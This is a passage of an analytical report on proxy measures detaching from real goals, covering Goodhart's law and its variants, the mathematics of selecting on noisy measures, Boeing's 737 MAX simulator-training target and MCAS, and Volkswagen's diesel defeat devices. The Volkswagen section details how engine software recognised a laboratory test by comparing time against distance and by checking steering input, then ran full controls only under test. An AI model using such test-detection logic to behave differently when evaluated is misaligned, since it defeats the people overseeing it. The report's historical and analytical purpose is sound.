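# When the Measured Target Replaced the Real Goal: Seven Cases from High-Stakes Industries Compared

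## How a measure can stop tracking the goal it stands for

A measure, or proxy, is an observable quantity that stands in for the real goal, an outcome people want but cannot easily observe. Schools use exam marks to measure how well they educate pupils, and police forces use the share of crimes they solve to measure how safe they keep a city. When someone attaches a reward, a penalty or a permission to some level of the measure, that level becomes a target, and people who care about the reward start trying to improve the measure. Often the real goal improves too. Detachment occurs when the measure improves or holds steady while the real goal does not. It has happened in aviation, car making, medical testing, banking, hospitals and oil refining, and some cases were fatal.

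Organisations still have good reasons to use measures. Progress towards many real goals can be seen only late or rarely. An airline can fly for years between accidents, so its managers learn very little from a monthly accident count. Other goals are matters of judgement on which honest observers would differ. A number is available now, allows comparison between branches, and lets a distant manager or regulator act without knowing the work. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) grants that metrics are useful both for measuring a system and for motivating the people in it, then discusses the damage that naive use can do. Motivation is the riskier use because it changes the behaviour being measured, as when a bonus for exam marks changes how teachers teach.

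### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for the problem, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the cash and deposits in an economy) that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account of the phrase's origin, that the oil shock and the inflation of those years could explain some of this. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

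Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers the following year. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In that respect he contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. But Goodhart thinks his remark also covers the behaviour of the authority that sets a target, which wants to show that it has met the target and may not intervene when it notices the people it regulates manipulating the figures.

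Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had proposed versions of a similar idea since 1969. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) accept that Campbell arguably has precedence. Under Campbell's law, as they quote it, the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how far pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test, so the scores lost their value as information and the teaching suffered.

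The best-known wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities and draws on an essay by Keith Hoskin about the history of accountability. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places the sentence in a passage on examination performance.

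These statements differ. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, and it could hold even if everyone involved were honest. Campbell's concerns people under pressure and includes harm to the activity itself, with heavier use of a measure bringing more corruption. Strathern's has neither Goodhart's "tend to" nor Campbell's variation by degree. Read literally, it condemns every target, which is a broader claim than the mathematics of selection supports.

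### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier essay by Garrabrant, argue that the one name covers at least four mechanisms.

In the *regressional* variant, anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. A school that awards a prize for the highest mark in a single exam rewards both ability and luck in which questions came up. A better exam reduces the effect, but only a perfect one would remove it.

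The *extremal* variant appears when someone pushes the measure beyond the range where anyone had observed its relation to the goal. A runner who got fitter with every extra mile at twenty miles a week gets injured at a hundred. Sometimes the relation was always more complicated than it appeared in the ordinary range. In other cases a different process takes over past some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can record.

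*Causal* failure happens when an intervention changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, holding a thermometer under a cold tap lowers the reading but doesn't reduce the fever.

The *adversarial* variant requires other people with their own goals. A café offers free cake for a five-star review, and its rating climbs while the coffee stays the same. The University of Bonn (2023) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French government paid a bounty for every rat's tail. People soon saw live rats without tails, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms.

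*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to Garrabrant's essay, objects that his regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. If taller basketball players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a guide among the very tall as among everyone else. Height was already an imperfect measure, and selecting on it does not make it worse. The response also finds "adversarial" too broad to be of much use. This is a fair complaint, since the label fits the café and the rat farm equally well. Manheim replied that failures among several agents are really single-agent failures set off by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who caused the trouble, the other labels describe how, and a single case can have two labels.

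### What selection does to the goal

The regressional variant has a model simple enough to give exact answers:

M = G + error

G is the real goal value of a candidate, such as a job applicant, a supplier or a plan, and M is the candidate's score on the measure, which equals G plus an error. Suppose that G and the error are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on zero. If a candidate scores 3, G and the error each account for half of that score on average, because their distributions are identical. The candidate's expected goal value is therefore 1.5.

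When the goal and the error have different variances, the share of the score to credit to the goal is the variance of G divided by the variance of M. If the error has four times the variance of the goal, that share is one fifth. A candidate who scores 3 then has an expected goal value of only 0.6, so anyone who takes the score at face value will be disappointed. Selecting on the score still helps, because a candidate who scores 4 has a higher expected goal value than one who scores 3.

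Goal and error need not be independent, of course. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the normal case with a covariance between them, that is, a tendency to rise together or in opposite directions. The share to credit to the goal becomes

(Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var error + 2 Cov)

They proved that ever stricter selection raises the expected goal value without limit as long as the goal varies more than the error, even though the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero. They call this case benign. When the error varies more than the goal, the same fraction can turn negative. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so a candidate who scores 3 has an expected goal value of −0.75. The covariance is likely to be negative when whatever inflates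 the score also reduces the goal, as when a teacher gives up ordinary lessons for test drill.

All of this assumes that errors follow a bell curve, under which enormous errors almost never occur. They are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, though still rare. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, so many people are ten times as rich as the average person but nobody is ten times as tall. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) starts from the standard result that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. Similarly, when the error in M has a much heavier tail than the goal, an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extreme error, and the candidate with that score is quite ordinary on the goal.

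Kwa and colleagues formalised this for a goal and an error that are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected goal value of those who pass approaches the average for all candidates as the pass mark rises without limit, so the most extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper bound, this expected value grows without limit. Whether a severe target is useless or excellent can therefore depend on the shape of the error's distribution far from the centre, where an organisation has the fewest observations.

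*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traced what happens on the way to that limit. It spread the goal evenly between 0 and 1 and gave the error a heavy-tailed power-law distribution, in which the probability density falls as a fixed power of the error's size. As the pass mark rose, the expected goal value of those who passed went up, then dropped sharply, and finally settled back towards the average without selection. Over part of the range, then, the highest scorers were worse on the goal than the moderately high scorers, even though nobody had cheated.

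When errors follow a power law, the candidates who pass with lower goal values score higher on average, because they overshoot the pass mark by more. They need a larger error to pass, and the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. For the distribution that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plotted, it is two thirds of that error. If the pass mark is 10, a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. When that candidate passes, the error averages 15 and the score averages 16. A candidate with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and when that candidate passes, the error and the score both average about 16.7.

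Even when a measure closely matches the goal across the whole population, selecting too strictly on it can work against the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that, for this kind of error, selecting more strictly than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%.

As long as the goal and the error are independent, a high goal value can only help a candidate pass, so those who pass are never worse on average than a random draw. This guarantee no longer holds once the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, so stricter selection lowers the expected goal value without limit. The example is artificial, but it resembles the familiar situation in which the weakest performers have the most to gain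 from inflating their figures.

### Gaming, surrogation, fraud and design error

Errors in the model happen to candidates, but people in an organisation can see the target and may choose their errors. Those who do so act in different states of mind. A language school might, for instance, pay its teachers a bonus for each pupil who passes a written test.

*Gaming* means improving the measure through actions that do not serve the real goal, whether or not they are legal. For example, teachers who spend the term drilling stock answers are gaming the test, but they are not breaking the law. *Fraud* requires deception. A teacher who corrects the answer sheets after the pupils have left is giving the school false information that it will rely on. This kind of fraud is a form of gaming, but much gaming is done openly.

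*Surrogation* is the habit of treating the measure as if it were the goal, with no intent to deceive. A head teacher, for example, may sincerely believe that a high pass rate is the same thing as fluency. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) gives an office example in which managers track staff progress with customer surveys, and staff come to think that their job is to raise survey scores. *Design error* can occur without misconduct or confusion on the teachers' part. If the test has no spoken component, pupils can pass it honestly and still be unable to order lunch in the language. Manheim and Garrabrant count a simple lack of foresight among the causes of causal failure.

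These kinds of conduct are hard to tell apart. The contractors in Texarkana argued in their defense that their agreed goal had been, by definition, higher scores on that one test. They may have believed this, which would make it surrogation, or they may have used it to excuse gaming, and an outsider would struggle to tell which. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The threat of prosecution may deter a teacher from altering answer sheets, but it won't correct a head teacher who believes the score is the goal, or fix a test that lacks a spoken component. The seven cases mix these kinds of conduct, sometimes within a single company.

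### Eight questions for a case

Hindsight makes almost any failed measure look foolish, so an account of a failure has to recover why sensible people once trusted the measure, as well as what went wrong with it. Eight questions cover the ground:

1. What did people want?
2. What did they measure?
3. Why did the measure once seem sound?
4. What pressure did anyone put on it?
5. How did detachment happen?
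6. How did it come to light?
7. Who suffered harm?
8. What changed afterwards?

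## Boeing 737 MAX and the target of no simulator training

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that entered service in May 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Most accounts of the crashes concentrate on the plane's flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The measure relevant to this report is the level of extra training that pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG (Next Generation), would need before flying the MAX. Boeing's target was a level that did not require a simulator.

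The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this "differences training" from Level A to Level E, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). At Level A, pilots can read a bulletin or highlighted pages of a manual, and nobody has to check what they remember. Level B covers differences that change procedures only slightly, and pilots can learn them through lectures, videos or a computer course, followed by an exam or a self-test. Level E requires time in a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

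The real goal was for pilots used to the older 737 to fly the new one safely, even when something broke. Nobody can check that in advance for every pilot and every fault. The training level was a reasonable stand-in because the FAA sets it according to how much the two aircraft differ. If they behave alike, a pilot with thousands of hours on one can use nearly all of the same skills on the other. But a manufacturer can reach Level B either by making the new aircraft like the old one or by leading the regulator to think the differences are smaller than they are.

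### What Level B was worth to Boeing

In 2011 Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. Airlines that already flew the 737 NG could move their pilots to the new model cheaply, provided the FAA agreed that a computer course was enough training.

Boeing wrote the target of no simulator training into a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. According to the House committee's summary, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the NG. The price cut depended on the FAA's ruling, whatever training pilots actually needed, though shorter accounts often describe it as a $1 million penalty per aircraft if pilots needed simulators.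 In January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so an unfavourable ruling could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In May 2013 Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX, emailed senior colleagues a list of 14 open design studies and risks. One item was to keep differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B. He listed threats to that limit, including the FAA's rules on crew alerts and an autopilot change that followed from adding MCAS. Teal later told committee staff that Level B was a "design objective", and that his job included meeting it as well as the regulatory requirements.

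Boeing promised in a July 2014 press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. The FAA provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016 and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours. A month later, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for developing the training.

### How MCAS worked and how it grew

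The 737 dates from 1967, when ground crews often loaded luggage by hand, so an aircraft that sat low was convenient. The engines on the NG clear the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle pitched the nose up further. Pilots also felt the resistance slacken as they pulled back on the control column during the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre the FAA requires for certification. The rules require a smooth response. Boeing's engineers first tried fitting small metal vanes to the wings, and when these did not solve the problem they turned to software.

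A sensor on the side of the nose sent the angle of attack to the flight control computer. If the angle was too high in the relevant flight conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It could do so again if the reading stayed high. Pilots could stop it by flipping two cutout switches, which cut electrical power to the stabilizer's controls, but they then had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

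In its first version, MCAS could act only at higher speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force exceeded set limits. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. The House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system afterwards or analyse what single or multiple failures would do to it. Teal, who had approved the change, told committee staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

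The MAX carries two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a backup, because its engineers expected pilots to recognise and correct it. The sensors were known to be fragile. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment had damaged one on an American aircraft. Boeing had also built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a military tanker, the KC-46. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

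In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. He was an Authorized Representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot who was trying to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked what faulty sensor data would do. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another conceded that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up in "a large mistrim", but did not think this was a safety issue. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had considered repeated MCAS activation and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

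### What the target did to the design and the manuals

That conclusion depended on how fast pilots would react. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's later requirements documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and stated that a pilot who took more than ten seconds could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. At least six of these documents, written between 2015 and 2018, included the ten-second finding. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and Boeing replied that no rule required it to.

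One slow response doesn't establish how airline pilots in general would react, though a professional test pilot is unlikely to be the slowest of them. The Senate Commerce Committee also collected whistleblowers' accounts of safety failures at the FAA. One whistleblower had put three crews in a simulator of the older NG and given them a runaway stabilizer, the same kind of fault that a false MCAS activation produces. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify it, all well over four seconds, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. All three recovered, but the test was informal and the simulator had no MCAS, so it is little evidence of whether they would have survived repeated activations.

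A slow reaction in the simulator was a reason to train pilots for the fault, but the training target discouraged Boeing from doing so. The target also affected the hardware in at least one case. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, which Boeing had already fitted to the 787. It is a computed estimate of speed that the aircraft can compare with its direct measurements. Managers rejected this safety feature because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The House committee does not establish that synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash.

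The target's effect on how Boeing described MCAS is better documented. Employees met in May and June 2013 to discuss what to call the system. An entry in the company's tracking database described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", with the cost coming from changes to manuals and training. According to the minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The employees therefore planned to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabilizer. An Authorized Representative, whose duty was to represent the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

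The description was technically true, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing also told the committee in September 2020 that its staff had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and called it new, and the committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA some of this information. But the FAA lacked a connected account. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that examined the certification, found that the information had reached separate groups in fragments. The panel believed that staff with the full details would probably have demanded a formal paper on MCAS, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

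Boeing told pilots less about MCAS than it told the regulator. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, later defended the removal, arguing that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, not system details. That principle is reasonable, but the 2013 minutes record a different motive.

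Boeing kept defending the target after meeting it, even when a customer wanted more training for its pilots. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote of a possible simulator requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Later that year he persuaded at least one airline not to give its pilots simulator sessions, although the airline had raised the idea itself and its choice would not have triggered a price reduction for Southwest.

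### The two crashes

The events leading to the first crash began on 28 October 2018, when a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false high readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the crew struggled against it. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

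The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft as flight 610. The faulty sensor set off a stall warning and produced false speed and altitude displays. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and it did so more than 20 times. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A diver died in the recovery operation.

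Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS; the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing that it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual. It also proposed Level A training on the system, which meant reading. The FAA warned on 1 March that Boeing's revised MCAS might not qualify for Level A.

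Nine days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The aircraft had no known technical faults, but soon after take-off its left sensor began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

### Who blamed whom

The House committee's account is the most detailed and the most partisan in origin, since the Democratic majority's staff wrote it. They blame Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and an FAA that had become too close to the company. They often write like prosecutors, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews, and the dated emails and minutes they quote would be just as strong as evidence in a more restrained document. The Senate inquiry, under a Republican chairman, did not focus on the MAX's certification, though it too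 described an FAA whose managers favoured the companies they regulated.

Indonesia's investigators found fault with both the aircraft and the airline's maintenance. In their final report, as the House committee cites it, they criticised a design vulnerable to a single sensor failure. They also noted that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. They rejected photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation because the photographs showed a different aircraft. Ethiopia's interim report traced the second crash to false sensor data and the MCAS activations that followed, and its final report, in December 2022, also attributed the crash to MCAS.

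The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an accident investigator independent of the FAA, objected to that final report. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the statement of cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures then in force, and that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. Earlier, in September 2019, the NTSB had instead criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots because they did not account for the effect of many simultaneous alerts on a crew.

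Experience alone does not settle the argument about the crews. Both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. The Ethiopian captain had over 5,500, including 103 on the MAX, but his first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. The captain had reportedly never trained on his airline's MAX simulator, although Ethiopian was among the first airlines to buy one. A better crew might well have saved flight 302, as the off-duty pilot helped save the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. But that would not justify Boeing's hazard assessment, which was valid only if ordinary crews could succeed reliably, including those who had never heard of MCAS.

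### Flaw or concealment

If Boeing had accepted simulator training from the beginning, the MAX would still have had larger engines and needed some remedy for its handling. Its test pilots would still have found the low-speed problem in 2016. None of the documents the House committee describes connects the choice of a single sensor with the training target. The flaw seems to have originated as a design error by engineers who expected too much of pilots.

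The target explains much of why the flaw survived. It gave employees a motive to present MCAS as an extension of something familiar, which made a thorough FAA review less likely. It also discouraged Boeing from telling pilots about a system whose safety case relied on their quick response. The approved training level stayed low while the demands on crews grew, a fairly pure case of detachment. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it was a causal failure with an adversarial element, because Boeing worked to influence the regulator's ruling without improving what pilots could do.

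Some of Boeing's disclosure failures had causes other than the training target. For example, an alert was supposed to tell MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error left it inoperative on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing learned of this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

Secrecy about MCAS also cannot fully explain the second crash, because Boeing had described the system to airlines four months earlier. The design may have been too dangerous even for crews who had been told about it. Alternatively, a written notice may be a poor substitute for practice, in which case the training target did harm that fuller disclosure in the manual would not have undone. The NTSB's criticism of the crew fits the second explanation better, because if the right procedure would have saved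 the aircraft, rehearsing it in a simulator would have been valuable.

### Regulators, courts and the families

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the United States did. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. In January 2020 Boeing gave up its target and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The FAA made the training compulsory when it lifted the grounding in November 2020. Boeing also changed MCAS to use both sensors.

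In response to the inquiries, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command, including how they can fail. This closes the gap that had allowed Boeing to keep the ten-second test to itself. The Act also strengthens protection for whistleblowers. It does not remove the old pressures, however. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one of the FAA's tests for recertifying the MAX, which used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

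The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out the history of the criminal case against Boeing. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that deferred prosecution. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted one of the two employees, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud charges in a separate trial, and no individual has been convicted over the deception.

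In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement under which Boeing would pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures, and the department would not prosecute. The district court dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025.

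Families of the victims asked the Fifth Circuit to set the agreement aside and reverse the dismissal, but the court refused on 31 March 2026. The judges held that the department had met its legal duty to confer with the families and had not misled them. They also held that the law on victims' rights gave them no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. If Boeing breaches the new agreement, the department can bring the charge again.

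Most of the civil suits were settled, according to *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. In May 2026, a jury in one of the remaining cases awarded $49.5 million to the family of a 24-year-old who died on the Ethiopian flight. In August, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*, 2026). Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the petition to the Fifth Circuit. At the August trial, she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time (Finn, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026).

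## Volkswagen and the laboratory emissions test

From model years 2009 to 2016, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the laboratory emissions test but exceeded the legal limit on the road, some by a factor of 40. Software in the engine's computer detected when a car was being tested and ran the full pollution controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000. Volkswagen admitted to installing such software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

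The pollutants were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form when nitrogen and oxygen react in a hot engine. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, an English High Court judgment on similar claims against other carmakers, Cockerill (2026) describes them as particularly dangerous in towns and cities, where most driving takes place. They also contribute to ozone and fine particles. The real goal was cleaner air in the places where people drive and live. The measure was the NOx a car emitted over a fixed driving cycle on rollers, and the target was a legal limit that each model had to meet before it could go on sale.

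### A published drive on rollers

*How They Did It* (2017), a study of the software by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the American city-driving test, the FTP-75 (Federal Test Procedure). The car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place. A driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments sample the exhaust. The cycle lasts 1,877 seconds, about 31 minutes, and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. It imitates a town route with frequent stops and includes both a cold and a hot start. Europe at the time used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which ended with a simulated stretch of motorway.

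Traffic, weather and the driver's habits affect a car's measured emissions on a real road, so two cars tested on different days are hard to compare. A fixed test cycle removes most of that variation. Publishing the cycle lets an independent laboratory repeat the test and lets a carmaker know in advance what its engine has to achieve. These advantages matter because a regulator can keep a failing model off the market.

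A carmaker that knows the speed, temperature and duration of the test can design the engine for those conditions and neglect all others. It can also program the car to detect the test conditions. The regulator measures only tailpipe emissions and does not see the software that controls them.

European legislators knew that manufacturers could design cars around the test or use software to recognise it. In the late 1990s, a draft report for a European Parliament committee, which Cockerill quotes, criticised the test because it took place at 20 to 22°C and because most trips in towns were too short for an engine to get as warm as it did in the laboratory. It said, "Manufacturers will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle." The committee's rapporteur, who knew that truck makers in the United States had used software to recognise tests, proposed a ban on such "defeat devices".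 The EU adopted one in 1998, and American law already had one, so the rule that Volkswagen's engineers broke was in place before their engine existed.

### What low nitrogen oxides cost

Diesel fuel burns more completely when the engine is hot and has plenty of oxygen, which reduces soot, but the same conditions produce more NOx. Most remedies for one pollutant therefore make the other worse or have drawbacks for the driver.

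Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine. Because that gas contains little oxygen, it lowers the combustion temperature and reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), but the engine produces more soot and generally burns more fuel. A second device, the lean NOx trap, stores NOx on a catalyst for between 30 and 300 seconds. The engine must then run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear the trap, which also uses extra fuel and produces soot. Larger engines mostly use selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to break down NOx. It is more effective than the trap, but the car has to carry a tank of the fluid that needs refilling.

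Heavy recirculation wears out the particulate filter sooner, because the filter collects soot that the engine has to burn off about every 500 kilometres. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load. The standard required 120,000 miles.

In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits, and its management wanted to sell the cars as "clean diesel". Its engineers concluded that they could not meet the NOx limit and still build a car that enough Americans would buy. They chose to cheat the test with software instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Some colleagues objected, and the two sides argued at a meeting led by Jens Hadler, the head of engine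 development, who let the project go ahead.

### How the software recognised a test

The engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine, came from the supplier Bosch. Contag and colleagues found that Bosch wrote the code and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting numerical values. The researchers worked from firmware (the software stored in the unit) and from Bosch's technical documents, many of which they got from enthusiasts who modify their cars. They could not be certain the documents were authentic, but they checked that key parts matched the code.

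A defeat device has two parts. One monitors whether an emissions test could be under way, and the other changes how the car behaves when a test has been ruled out. Mistaking an ordinary trip for a test only loses a little fuel economy, because the car stays clean, but switching to the dirty mode during a test might expose the scheme. Volkswagen's software therefore treated every trip as a possible test until something ruled that out. General Motors had used a much cruder check in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so when a driver turned it on, the engine switched to a richer fuel mixture that pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit.

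In the version that Contag and colleagues describe in most detail, the check began when the engine started. The temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil had to be between −50 and 140°C, and the air pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres. Nearly every start met these conditions. The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested, such as too many engine revolutions or too much time since the driver first pressed the accelerator.

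The most elaborate check compared time with distance. The software stored up to seven pairs of curves, and each pair set a minimum and a maximum distance for every moment of the trip. Several of the pairs closely match official test cycles, including the FTP-75. If a pair allowed 3 to 4 miles after ten minutes and the car had covered 6, the software ruled out that pair for the rest of the trip. Once it had ruled out every pair, it switched the engine to its normal road settings.

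In its documents, Bosch called the result of this check the "customer-specific acoustic condition"; the customer was Volkswagen. Other parts of the software used this condition to choose between two sets of values, such as those for the amount of fuel injected or exhaust recirculated. In the documents that Contag and colleagues examined, the condition affected two subsystems in 2005 and as many as ten by 2009. The time and distance check first appeared in May 2007 with five pairs of curves, and later had seven.

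Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in clean mode, which put more stress on the hardware. They explained the problem and the defeat device to two senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding the device. In 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen reversed the default so that cars started in road mode and switched to clean mode only when the software detected a test. It also made the software check the steering wheel, because a driver hardly needs to turn it when a car is tested on rollers. The company installed these changes in existing cars through a software update and told customers and regulators that the update would improve durability and emissions.

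### A survey of 926 firmware images

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the device, Contag and colleagues wrote CurveDiff, a program that analyses firmware without running it. It looks for code that uses the time since the engine started to look up a value on each of two curves, then checks whether the distance travelled lies between those values. CurveDiff then compares the curves with published test cycles, because a close match is strong evidence that the code was written to detect a test.

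Of 926 firmware images, 406 (44%) contained a potential defeat device of this kind. The images spanned eight years and more than a dozen Volkswagen group models. Because they were software versions collected from a Volkswagen repair portal and car-tuning sites, the 44% is a poor estimate of the share of cars on the road with a potential defeat device.

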